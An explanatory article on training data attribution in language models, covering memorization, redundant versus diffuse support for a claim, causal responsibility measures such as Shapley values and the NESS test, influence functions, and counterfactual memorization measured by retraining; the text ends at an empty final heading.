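# Whether a language model's claim can be explained by a small set of training documents

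## What it would take for a few documents to explain a claim

Training data attribution is the study of which training documents account for what a language model writes. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of web pages, books and other documents that can number in the billions. Researchers start with one output and try to trace it back to the documents behind it, but for some outputs there may be no short list of such documents.

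When a person types "The capital city of France is", a language model may continue with "Paris". *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sentence to illustrate what it means for a model to have learned a fact. A model may also respond to a few words by reciting a passage from an obscure web page, such as a private individual's name and phone number. For example, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had memorized the contact details that a man called Peter had put online, according to AIhub's *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021). About 13% of the memorized examples contained names or contact information of people or companies.

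The obvious source of the model's claim about the phone number is the page that contains it. The fact about Paris appears in encyclopedias, travel guides and school quizzes, and it is hard to see why any one of them should be singled out as responsible.

Even the document that seems to be the obvious source of a claim can be the wrong explanation. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that passages which seem to occur once in the training data may occur more often than a text search counts. In other cases, a copy of the model saved before it trained on the passage could already produce it. *Position* (2026) adds that many apparent cases of memorization from a single exposure are reconstructions of templated text. For example, a model could rebuild the boilerplate around a stranger's phone number from a template, but not the number itself.

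### How training loses track of its sources

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a program splits the corpus into tokens (words or parts of words) and feeds them to the model in batches. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The program calculates which change to each weight would have raised the probability of the token that came next. It combines these changes over the batch, moves every weight a small step, and goes on to the next batch. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the same account for lay readers, with parameter values "adjusted slightly" as the model learns.

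A single document is a tiny part of a model's training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran one official stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights. The model had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens before this stage, which has 23,852 updates. Each update uses 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, so a page that fills one chunk supplies about a five-hundredth of one update. A single paragraph supplies even less. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) placed a 194-token passage in one batch of a much smaller model's training, where it made up 0.074% of the tokens to predict.

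Each update changes the weights by the combined effect of a batch of documents, and this total doesn't show what each document contributed. Later batches change the same weights again, by amounts that depend on where the earlier batches left them, so nobody can tell from a finished weight which document produced it. Models also learn facts gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented entities into the training of OLMo models. The probability of an invented fact rose just after an update that included it, then fell as training moved on to other text. Each further exposure to the fact added to whatever remained.

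A model that asserts something has no pointer back to a source. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they learned, and attributes this to standard pretraining, which makes no provision for attribution. The remedy was to write an identifier into each training document and then train the model to output the identifier along with its answer. This worked reasonably well on a synthetic corpus of fictitious biographies, but each fact in that corpus belonged to exactly one original document, which makes it a much easier case than the Paris example.

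An ordinary model will still name a source when asked, but it generates the name from the same weights as the claim instead of looking it up. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that researchers do not yet consider models reliable enough to verify facts from their weights alone.

OpenAI also says on its page that its models keep no copies of their training data. That may be true of stored files, but *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorization as encoding specific training sequences in the weights, to the point where the model gives them very high probability. A model can memorize a passage in this sense without recording where it came from.

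### Measuring a claim in nats

A claim here means a specific assertion in a model's output. A researcher measures a claim by fixing a prompt and recording the probability that the model gives to the words that complete the assertion. Chang and colleagues did this with sentences from passages they had invented. The model had to supply the closing words "Zorgon's leadership" in one about political reform on Mars.

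Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. A gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, and a gain of 0.1 nats multiplies it by about 1.11. If training raises the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 90%, the claim gains 4.5 nats. The scale is convenient because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

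That sum shows how different the two outputs are. Studies of memorization commonly test whether a model can continue a training text for 50 tokens. If a model that never saw the page would guess each token correctly half the time, its probability of producing the whole continuation is about one in a quadrillion, or −35 nats. A model that assigns each correct token a probability of 99% produces the passage about 60% of the time, or −0.5 nats. Something in the training data has to supply the 34-nat difference, and few documents could, whereas the 4.5 nats for Paris could come from almost anywhere in the data.

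Some studies report an average per token instead. Banaei and colleagues define a document's gain as its mean log-probability per token in a model trained with it, minus the same figure for a twin trained without it. A gain of 0.02 nats per token over a thousand-token page comes to 20 nats for the page, but we can infer little from it about any one claim on the page, because that claim's log-probability per token may have risen by much more than the average or not at all.

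Explaining a claim also requires deciding when a model counts as knowing it. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, ask whether a model that generates an assertion with 10% probability "knows" it. Nadkarni and colleagues count a fact as learned when the model picks the right answer from a list of candidates. Either choice is defensible, but it affects which documents seem to matter. If the threshold is 50% probability, a document that moves a claim from 48% to 52% looks decisive, although it raises the claim's log-probability by only 0.08 nats.

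### Four questions about a document

Saying that a document is responsible for a model's claim can mean four things: the document states the claim, it made the model more likely to make the claim, the model would not have made the claim without it, or it would have been enough on its own to produce the claim.

A supporting document is a training document whose text states or entails the claim, whether or not it affected the model. A reader can identify one by reading it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this kind of link corroborative and point out that it does not depend on the model. If a different model had produced the same sentence, the same documents would support it. Reading still takes some judgment, because a document can support a claim without stating it. Akyürek and colleagues give the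 example of a text saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, which supports the claim that he was born in Hawaii. It is just as easy to mistake a page for support because it mentions both Paris and France, even though it never says that Paris is the capital of France.

A document that raised the claim's probability is one of its causes, and Worledge and colleagues call this link contributive. The leave-one-out effect measures it as the change in the claim's probability if the model were retrained without that document. A document can have such an effect without supporting the claim. For example, a page that gives Rome as the capital of Italy might make "Paris" likelier by teaching the sentence pattern. A supporting document can also have almost no effect. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9% when it is trained on another travel guide, the guide can add at most 0.001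 nats to the log-probability at that point.

Measuring a leave-one-out effect takes two complete training runs that are identical except for the one document, because chance differences between the runs can hide the effect. Speck and Shepard made 24 such comparisons, training 32 small models from scratch and checking that each pair had exactly the same weights up to the step before the text differed. Doing this for every document in a corpus of billions is impractical, so most work relies on influence scores, which estimate the effect without retraining.

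A document was necessary if the model would not have made the claim without it. This is a stricter test than whether the document made the claim more probable, and many documents that did so will fail it. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the model's loss (its error on the words in question) from a change in its output. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If the model retrained without some source answers "3,475,000 meters", it is still making the same claim, so the source was not necessary, even if the loss changed a lot. Nadkarni and colleagues make the related, more general point that a change to the data can affect a behavior without being its only cause and without making it disappear.

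A group of documents may be necessary for a claim even when no single document is. A removal set is a set of documents that, if removed together before training, would stop the model making the claim. The idea comes from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Datamodels* (2022) uses the term data support for the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes a model misclassify a given input. To estimate its size, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 examples and trained 20 models on each reduced dataset to average out chance. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for such sets behind the decisions of simple text classifiers. In one case, a classifier had wrongly marked a favorable film review as negative, and removing a single training example, a hostile review with superficially similar wording,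 would have reversed the decision. Most sets were larger, and the average size ranged from 134 to 569 examples depending on the task.

Those sizes are upper limits, because nobody can try every combination. Thirty documents form more than a billion possible subsets. Yang and colleagues also caution that there may be several different sets of documents whose removal would each overturn a decision, so finding one set doesn't show that it is the only explanation, or the best one.

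A set of documents is sufficient for a claim if training on it, together with the unrelated rest of the corpus, would be enough for the model to make the claim. The unrelated documents are needed because a model trained on only one page about France would not have learned English. Removing a set from the corpus doesn't show whether it is sufficient. To test that, the model would have to be trained with the set but without the other documents related to the claim.

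### Few documents or very many

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) asks whether a typical response splices together a handful of training examples or draws on influence spread over millions. "A handful" is ambiguous because the four questions can have different answers. A claim might have a tiny sufficient set and an enormous removal set. The claim about Paris could well be like this. Perhaps a few clear statements would be enough to teach the fact, while stopping the model from making the claim would mean deleting nearly every page that implies it. For the recited phone number, one page may be both the sufficient set and the removal set.

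If a few documents explain a claim in the strong sense, with a small removal set, then deleting them and retraining should sharply lower the claim's probability, while deleting the same number of other documents should barely change it. If the documents are also sufficient, adding one or two of them to a corpus that lacks the claim should restore most of the probability. Influence scores should be concentrated on a few documents, and these should be the same documents when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

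If very many documents explain a claim, deleting any short list of them should change almost nothing, and the leave-one-out effect of each document should be too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs. The claim should weaken only as the deletions grow large. But a deletion that leaves the claim intact doesn't by itself show that support is diffuse, meaning that each of many documents adds a little and none would be enough alone. The support could also be redundant, meaning that several documents could each produce the claim alone.

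Whether an error comes from a few documents or thousands matters to someone auditing a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose for a common drug. If one bad page is behind the error, the auditor can find it, have the developer drop it before the next training run, and tell the people affected where the error came from. If the error rests on thousands of pages, a list of the ten most similar ones is only a sample of texts that agree with the model, and deleting them would not fix the error. *DataDignity* (2026), a project on finding candidate sources for model outputs, lists misinformation forensics and copyright analysis among its uses, but warns that a high-ranked document is evidence of source support and "not a definitive causal claim". Yang and colleagues describe another use, in which a student disputes a grade from an automated essay marker. The student could object to particular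 training examples if the removal set were small, but would have very little to argue with if it contained half a million.

Several kinds of evidence help determine which claims a few documents can explain. Theoretical work describes how documents can combine to support a claim. Researchers have also retrained models on different subsets of a corpus, removed the documents that state a fact, and inserted new documents to track what the model retains. Where retraining is too expensive, they estimate documents' influence from the model's weights or search the corpus for text that matches the output.

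## Redundant support and diffuse support

If a claim barely changes when researchers retrain a model without one document, the claim's support may be redundant or diffuse. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how different the two can be. Suppose a model makes a claim whenever it gives the claim a probability above 0.5.

In the redundant case, eight interchangeable documents state the claim and nothing else in the corpus is relevant to it. If the corpus contains k of these documents, the probability is 1 − 0.4^k. One document gives 0.6, two give 0.84, and all eight give 0.9993. Removing one of the eight lowers the probability by 0.00098.

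In the diffuse case, 900 documents each add 0.001 to the probability, bringing it to 0.9, and removing one lowers it by 0.001. The leave-one-out effects in the redundant and diffuse cases differ by less than 2%, and in a real model the chance differences between training runs would probably be much larger than either effect.

In the redundant case, a developer has to delete all eight documents to stop the model making the claim, because any one that remains gives a probability of 0.6. In the diffuse case, the developer has to delete 400, which brings the probability to exactly 0.5. Teaching the claim to a new model takes one document in the redundant case and 501 in the diffuse case. Deleting a single document doesn't stop the claim in either case, so when researchers estimate that single training sequences have little influence on a model's output, the result fits both structures. Duplicates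 also lower a text's counterfactual memorization (how much better models predict the text when trained with it than without it), because the remaining copies make up for the missing one.

Larger deletions distinguish the two cases. If the developer deletes half of the supporting documents, the redundant claim still has a probability of 0.97, while the diffuse claim drops to 0.45 and the model stops making it. The redundant claim's probability stays high until almost all of its supporting documents are deleted, then falls sharply.

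In the opposite case, every document is necessary. Suppose five documents each add 0.11, for a total of 0.55. Removing any one of them leaves 0.44, and the model no longer makes the claim. This joint case might arise when a claim follows only from several pages read together. The leave-one-out effect is over a hundred times larger than in the other two cases, but no single document explains the claim.

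These set sizes depend on the threshold. If the model had to reach 0.7 before we counted it as making the claim, one document would no longer be enough in the redundant case, and deleting seven of the eight would stop the model from making it. If the threshold were 0.4, none of the five documents in the joint case would be necessary.

### Ways of sharing out responsibility

Lawyers, philosophers and game theorists study versions of this problem, such as the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house. Four of their measures can be applied to training documents: the leave-one-out effect, the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility and the NESS test. They give quite different results for the same three cases.

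| | Redundant case (8 documents) | Diffuse case (900 documents) | Joint case (5 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with every document | 0.9993 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Smallest removal set | 8 | 400 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 1 | 501 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.00098 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/8 | 1/400 | 1 |
| Passes the NESS test | yes | yes | yes |

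The leave-one-out effect is close to what lawyers call the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, describe this test as dominant in modern philosophy, law and economics, but argue that it is inadequate. It is inadequate in the redundant case because each of the eight documents gets almost no credit. Their effects add up to 0.008, although deleting all eight would remove the whole 0.9993. In the diffuse case, the effects do add up to the full 0.9. A publisher can use the leave-one-out effect to find out what would change if a developer dropped one page and nothing else, but not to decide whether the page contributed.

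The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. A document's Shapley value is the amount it raises the probability when it is added to the corpus, averaged over every possible order of adding the documents one at a time. In the redundant case, the first document added raises the probability by 0.6, the second by 0.24, the third by 0.096, and the last by 0.00098. Each document is equally likely to be added in any position, so each has a Shapley value of 0.125. In the diffuse case, a document raises the probability by 0.001 whenever it is added, so its Shapley value is 0.001.

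These shares always add up to the total, which makes the Shapley value attractive for dividing payments among data providers, but it doesn't show what would happen after a deletion. Suppose that any one of five documents is enough to raise the probability to 0.55 and the other four then add nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 0.11, as in the joint case, but a developer would have to delete all five to stop the claim, whereas deleting one is enough in the joint case. Copying also distorts the shares. If a publisher who owns one of the eight redundant documents posted eight more copies of it, the publisher would own nine of sixteen, and its share would rise from an eighth to more than half while the model's behavior stayed practically the same. The exact calculation also requires the probability for every subset of the documents, which means 256 subsets for eight documents and far too many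 to evaluate for 900.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe an election that Mr. B wins 11–0. He would have won without any one of those votes, so by the but-for test no single vote caused the win. They remark that in ordinary language we would call the cause "diffuse". They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Five other people would have to switch sides before one vote decided the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr. B had won 6–5, each of his voters would have had a degree of 1.

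The degree measures how close a document is to being necessary. Seven of the eight redundant documents would have to be removed before the claim depended on the last one, so each has a degree of 1/8. In the diffuse case, 399 others would have to be removed first, so each document has a degree of 1/400. In effect, the degree is one divided by the size of the smallest removal set that includes the document. It distinguishes the redundant case from the diffuse case only by the number of deletions, so each of 400 interchangeable documents would also have a degree of 1/400, even though any one of them could teach the model the claim alone.

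The degrees don't work as shares either, because they don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 2.25 in the diffuse case and to 5 in the joint case. Halpern (2014) warns in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the degree doesn't behave like a probability. His example is a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. Each has a degree of 1/2 if either alone would have started the fire, and a degree of 1 if the wood was so wet that it took both.

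Another weakness is that the degree depends only on the smallest removal set. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, two of whom can each change the outcome by acting together with the third. All three get a degree of 1/2, although the third player belongs to both pairs. A claim could have the same structure if one document says a novelist was born in Hawaii, a second says she was born in Hilo, and a third says that Hilo is in Hawaii. Either the first document alone or the other two together would be enough to teach the claim that she was born in Hawaii. Stopping the claim means deleting the first document and one of the others, so every document has a degree of 1/2. If we count only whether the model makes the claim, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the first document and 1/6 to each of the others, which seems closer to how most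 people would see it. However, *A Game-Theoretic Account* notes that the degree has the advantage of allowing comparisons between different situations, whereas the Shapley-based value compares players within one.

Halpern himself calls the degree "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives, such as halving the responsibility for every change needed. The eight redundant documents would then have a responsibility of 1/128 each, while the number for each of the 900 diffuse documents would be too small to be useful. We can't determine from the training data which formula to prefer. The underlying definition of a cause has also changed since. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) offers a simpler version and concedes that handling the standard counterexamples well doesn't prove it right.

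Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations someone thinks possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an auditor might know that one of ten pages caused a model's error, but not which one. Scoring each page 0.1 would fairly summarize the auditor's uncertainty, but the support would not be diffuse, because deleting the right page would fix the error.

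### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Halpern credits the idea to the legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and its detailed form to Richard Wright. Wright and Puppe trace the approach to John Stuart Mill. Fumerton and Kress (2001), though writing as critics, called Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area in recent years in *Causation and the Law*.

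Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. Each of the eight redundant documents passes because it is sufficient by itself. Each of the 900 diffuse documents passes too. Any 501 of them give a probability of 0.501, but removing one lowers it to exactly 0.5, and the model no longer makes the claim.

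The test therefore recognizes contributions that the but-for test misses, as intended. But it gives only a yes-or-no answer, so the result is the same for a document that would have been enough alone and one that supplied a thousandth of the support. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) separates causation from legal responsibility and final liability. By that reasoning, showing that a publisher's page was one of 900 causes of a false claim would not settle whether the publisher is liable.

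Halpern's main objection is that the test doesn't define "sufficient". In one of his examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, so the poisoning passes the test, even though the shot killed her. Wright answers that the poison counts only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that drinking the tea is just as sufficient without that condition, since Pamela dies either way. He also asks how many other conditions, such as the absence of an antidote, belong in the set.

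Both problems arise in training. The eighth document to state a claim may add almost nothing, like one more travel guide that mentions Paris, but it passes the NESS test because it could have taught the claim if the others had been absent. It might also have kept the model from forgetting the claim, the way models forgot the invented facts in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The list of documents doesn't record their order, so finding out which happened would require following the model through training. The missing conditions are a problem because a set of documents is sufficient only together with the unrelated rest of the corpus, and someone has to decide what is unrelated. A page about Rome could be either background or support for the claim about Paris.

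Whether a document counts as a cause can also depend on whether other documents can be removed in part or only whole. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause an injury. If the first defendant could only discharge everything or nothing, the 13 units are not a cause, because they are too few alone and unnecessary alongside the 15. If the first defendant could have discharged 4 units instead, the 13 are a cause. Likewise, a short note may count as a cause of a claim if an editor can cut a long article down to one paragraph, but not if the only choice is to keep or delete the whole article, as in a document-level analysis.

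### Searching for the smallest removal set

We know the removal sets in the invented example because we know the formula, but for a real model someone has to search for them. Yang and colleagues used a greedy search to find removal sets for their text classifiers. They estimated how much removing each training example would shift the predicted probability, sorted the examples by that estimate, and added up the shifts from the top of the list until the total was large enough to reverse the decision.

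They then refined the result by updating the classifier's weights as if the first set had been removed, estimating the shifts again and looking for a smaller set within the first. With a classifier that used word counts as its input, the average set shrank from 247 examples to 151 on movie reviews and from 808 to 415 on hate speech. The first search had therefore found sets that were much larger than necessary, and the refined sets may not be the smallest either. If retraining confirms that removing a set of 151 examples works, the smallest removal set contains at most 151 examples, but it could contain only three.

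A set that nobody has tested by retraining doesn't establish even that much. On tweets, with input features from BERT, an earlier language model, the refined search returned a set for 90% of the test cases, but retraining reversed the decision in only 68%. The larger sets from the first search worked slightly more often, in 73% of cases. On movie reviews with word counts, nearly every set worked.

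Failing to find a set is even weaker evidence. For graded essays, the search found no set about nine times out of ten. That could mean that the decisions were robust, or that adding up separate estimates missed sets that existed. The redundant case shows how badly this method can fail. Each of the eight documents has a leave-one-out effect of 0.00098, so the sum predicts that deleting all eight would lower the probability from 0.999 to about 0.991. A greedy search would run out of documents and report that no removal set exists. In the diffuse case, adding the effects gives exactly the right answer, and the search would stop at 400 documents.

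Yang and colleagues also compared the size of the sets with the classifier's confidence. The two were related, but some confident decisions depended on only a few examples, so a high probability does not show that support is broad. In the invented example, too, the redundant claim has the higher probability but needs far fewer deletions.

Yang and colleagues searched for removal sets in a favorable setting. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence and has a single best set of weights for a given dataset. A language model isn't guaranteed to have one. Yang and colleagues note that when training has random elements, the members of a removal set could depend on the random seed, so an auditor might find different sets for different training runs.

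Changing training documents can have more effect than deleting them. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, searched for the smallest set of training examples whose labels would have to change to reverse a classifier's decision. This set was usually under 2% of the training data, and smaller than the set that would have to be removed. In one test they deliberately mislabeled 1,000 of 9,632 training texts. The classifier then marked a harmless sentence about people paying wages as hate speech, and the search traced the error to a single mislabeled text that read "Worker." These searches also need checking, because retraining confirmed only 51% to 87% of the sets, depending on the data. For a language model, the equivalent would be editing pages to name Lyon as the capital of France, rather than deleting the pages. Changing a claim may therefore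 require editing far fewer pages than the number that support it.

### Near-duplicates and the sum of their scores

Research on influence functions has tried to repair the habit of adding up. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example in two steps: how the removal would shift the model's weights, and how that shift would change some quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on a test example. For a group, the standard method is to add the individual estimates. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term:

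estimated change in loss = (1/N) g·u + (1/2N²) u·Hu

Here N is the number of training examples, u is the sum of the shifts associated with the examples in the group (before dividing by N), g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the curvature of the loss. The first term is the usual sum. The second term can be written as a sum over pairs of examples, and where the loss curves upward, it is large when the examples push the weights in the same direction.

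For a group of n near-identical examples, the first term grows in proportion to n and the second in proportion to n². If removing one example gives a first term of 0.001 and a second term of 0.0001 in added loss, removing a hundred copies gives 0.1 and 1.0, so the ordinary sum would miss most of the increase in loss. When examples are added instead, the first term changes sign and the second doesn't. The sum then overstates the benefit, because the second copy of a useful text adds less than the first.

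Heo and colleagues also derived the pairwise term for logistic regression. Two similar examples with the same label are redundant, while two with different labels complement each other because together they help locate the decision boundary. The strength of each interaction depends on the model's remaining error on both examples. Once the model predicts them almost perfectly, the pairwise term and the individual scores nearly vanish. This is a problem for well-known facts, which are the claims most likely to have redundant support.

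A test of the method compared its estimates with the real changes in test loss when small models were retrained without whole groups of examples. It covered six combinations of dataset and model, including handwritten digits, photographs and measurements of concrete strength. Each group consisted of a random example and its nearest neighbors as judged by the model's outputs, usually 400 examples in all. Similar examples were chosen to make the test hard for methods that add up individual scores. The agreement of those methods with retraining ranged from strong on the digits to almost none on harder data. Adding the pairwise term gave the best result in all six combinations and improved the rank correlation by as much as 0.67.

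A rank correlation measures whether the method puts the groups in the right order, but not whether the predicted changes are the right size. The size determines whether a claim falls below a threshold. Heo and colleagues measured the average loss over a test set, which is a much broader target than one claim.

Measuring the effects of pairs may not be enough for heavily redundant claims. In the redundant case, removing two documents lowers the probability by 0.0034, more than twice the effect of removing one. If we add the extra effect for all 28 pairs to the eight individual effects, the predicted fall from deleting all eight documents rises from 0.008 to 0.05, but the true fall is 0.9993. Most of the effect appears only when the last few documents are removed, so removing two while the other six remain can't reveal it.

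Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose training data for a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned the model on them. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 across seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. They explain that the top-scoring examples resemble one another, so a selection of them is highly repetitive. They did not retrain the language model without particular groups of examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pairwise term can predict how deleting a set of documents would affect a claim.

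## Counterfactual memorization measured by retraining

The most direct way to find out whether a language model depends on a document is to train some models with it and some without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this comparison for every document in three corpora of about two million documents each. They defined a document's counterfactual memorization as:

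mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here x is the document, S is a random subset of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is that model's accuracy on x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by giving a model the real text up to each token and counting how often its top prediction for the next token was right. If models trained on a news article correctly predict 60% of its tokens on average and other models predict 35%, the article's counterfactual memorization is 0.25.

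The formula adapts an earlier definition for classifiers from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). That definition takes the probability that a classifier gives a training example its recorded label and subtracts the same probability for a classifier trained without that example. Feldman argued that accurate learning requires some memorization in this sense. In a dataset of bird photographs, for instance, some species and viewpoints appear only once. A learning algorithm can't tell whether a lone example is an outlier or belongs to an uncommon type that will turn up again, so it has to memorize both to get the uncommon types right. If the argument carries over to text, single documents should matter most for facts that the corpus states only once.

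### One pool of models for every document

Feldman's definition involves removing one example and keeping all the others, so scoring each example takes many training runs to average out random variation between them. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that scoring 50,000 examples to within about 0.1 would take millions of runs.

They trained a pool of models instead, each on a random part of the data. For each document, a researcher can split the same pool into models that trained on it and models that didn't, then compare the two groups. The other documents fall into both groups at random, so their effects roughly cancel out. The precision depends on the number of models rather than the number of documents, so a few hundred models can score millions of documents.

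The pool can also reveal effects too small to detect by direct comparison. An earlier team looked for single training images that affected how a classifier labeled individual handwritten digits, and found none. Feldman and Zhang found some in the same dataset.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models for each of three corpora: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B:en (English Wikipedia articles). Each model had about 112 million weights and trained 60 times over on a random 25% of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. Ranking the documents with only 192 of the models gave a correlation of at least 0.99 with the ranking from all 400. A much smaller pool would be less reliable. *TRAP* (2026) uses just two models, trained on opposite halves of the data, and notes that the result is correct on average but noisy.

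However, a high score shows that a document matters to models trained on a random quarter of the corpus, and the document might matter little to a model trained on all of it. In the redundant case from the previous section, deleting one of the eight documents from the full corpus lowers the claim's probability by only 0.00098. A random quarter of the corpus is usually missing most of the other seven, so including the document there raises the probability by 0.19 on average, almost 200 times as much. In the diffuse case, the effect stays at 0.001.

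### Which documents score high

The highest-scoring documents in RealNews look unusual. A 1937 news report in all capital letters scored 0.65. A page of greyhound racing results scored 0.63, while an article in Arabic and English and a recipe for wonton soup each scored 0.58. Reports of specific events scored lower. An article about a Texas school that suspended a student for a remark about homosexuality scored 0.28, and one about the arrest of a human rights campaigner in Bahrain scored 0.15.

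Texts built from templates scored lowest. Two notices about new stock options, with similar wording but different companies and prices, each scored 0.036. On Wikipedia, low-scoring texts included the many short articles stating that some place is an unincorporated community in Virginia. These articles make factual claims, but a model can predict most of their words from other articles of the same type.

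A score of 0.15 is not unusual, because 60 passes of training raised the scores of almost all articles. The RealNews models correctly guessed 47.6% of the tokens in their own training articles, but only 31.1% in a validation set of articles that no model had trained on. Feldman notes that the average memorization score should equal this kind of gap, which would put the average RealNews article at about 0.165. The other figures are consistent with that, since 85% of articles never rose above 0.2 at any stage of training and only 0.5% never rose above 0.1. So the Bahrain article was memorized about as much as a typical article, and the report in capitals was memorized about four times as much.

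A low score can also mean that the models never learned the text. Some documents were so garbled that even the models trained on them guessed poorly, so the two groups' accuracies differed little. To separate these documents from easy texts, such as a stock-option notice, Zhang and colleagues also added the two accuracies together. The sum is high for easy texts and low for garbled ones.

Repeated texts scored lower, as expected when other copies can make up for a missing one. About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Studies that count how often models reproduce a text find instead that more copies lead to more reproduction. Counterfactual memorization is therefore a poor measure of how likely a model is to repeat a text, but a good way to find texts for which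 one document made a large difference.

### Tracing a text to one training document

A document can also help a model predict some other text. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues used the same two groups of models but tested their accuracy on the other text:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

They call this counterfactual influence. Measuring it requires no further training, because the 400 models can be tested on any text. The researchers measured it for the validation articles and for 24,576 articles written by Grover, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on RealNews. The table gives some of their pairs.

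| Text the models had to predict | Training document | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Validation: Reuters report on archaeologists in an Israeli cave | Another copy of the same report | 0.378 |
| Validation: report on a book by the former pope Benedict XVI | Almost the same report on another website | 0.121 |
| Validation: report on an ice hockey game | Another website's report on the game, partly reworded | 0.067 |
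| Validation: report on a recall of turkey meat | A more detailed report on the recall | 0.036 |
| Written by Grover: exchange rates in Azerbaijan on April 15 | Exchange rates in Azerbaijan on March 15 | 0.181 |
| Written by Grover: forecast of the Indian monsoon | Reuters forecast of the 2018 monsoon | 0.022 |

In the first pair, models trained with one particular document were 38 percentage points more accurate than models trained without it. This is strong evidence that a language model's predictions can depend on a single document. Because the researchers varied the training data themselves, the evidence doesn't rest on resemblance between the texts.

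Such pairs were rare, and for most validation articles, every training document had an influence close to zero. The articles that did depend on particular documents usually had one or a few strong influences and only tiny ones from the rest. The highest influences on Grover's articles were about half as large as those on the validation articles. Zhang and colleagues plot these distributions but don't count how many articles depended on one document. Feldman and Zhang did a similar count for images, looking for training images that were at least moderately memorized and raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, 2.9% of the test images had such an influence, and nearly nine out of ten of those had only one.

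With two million training documents and 400 models, some documents will appear to help with a text by chance. The researchers saw no relationship between the texts in pairs that scored below 0.02. The method is therefore good at finding a dominant document but poor at finding support spread across many documents, because each one's small effect would be lost in this noise.

The two Grover examples also show that a training document can influence a text without being the source of its claims. One Grover article gives the euro as 1.9225 Azerbaijani manats, while the training document gives 1.9241. The other forecasts monsoon rain at 96% of the long-term average, while the training document forecasts 97%. Neither training document contains the figure that a reader would want to trace. The documents helped the models predict the surrounding words, which make up most of each text and therefore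 most of its score.

The influence scores come from retraining the 112-million-weight models, not Grover, so they measure how much a document helped those models predict Grover's text. Grover also trained on all of RealNews, including documents outside the two million in the study. A small model might depend on the March exchange rates for wording that Grover had learned from hundreds of similar notices.

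### Near-duplicates and answers to questions

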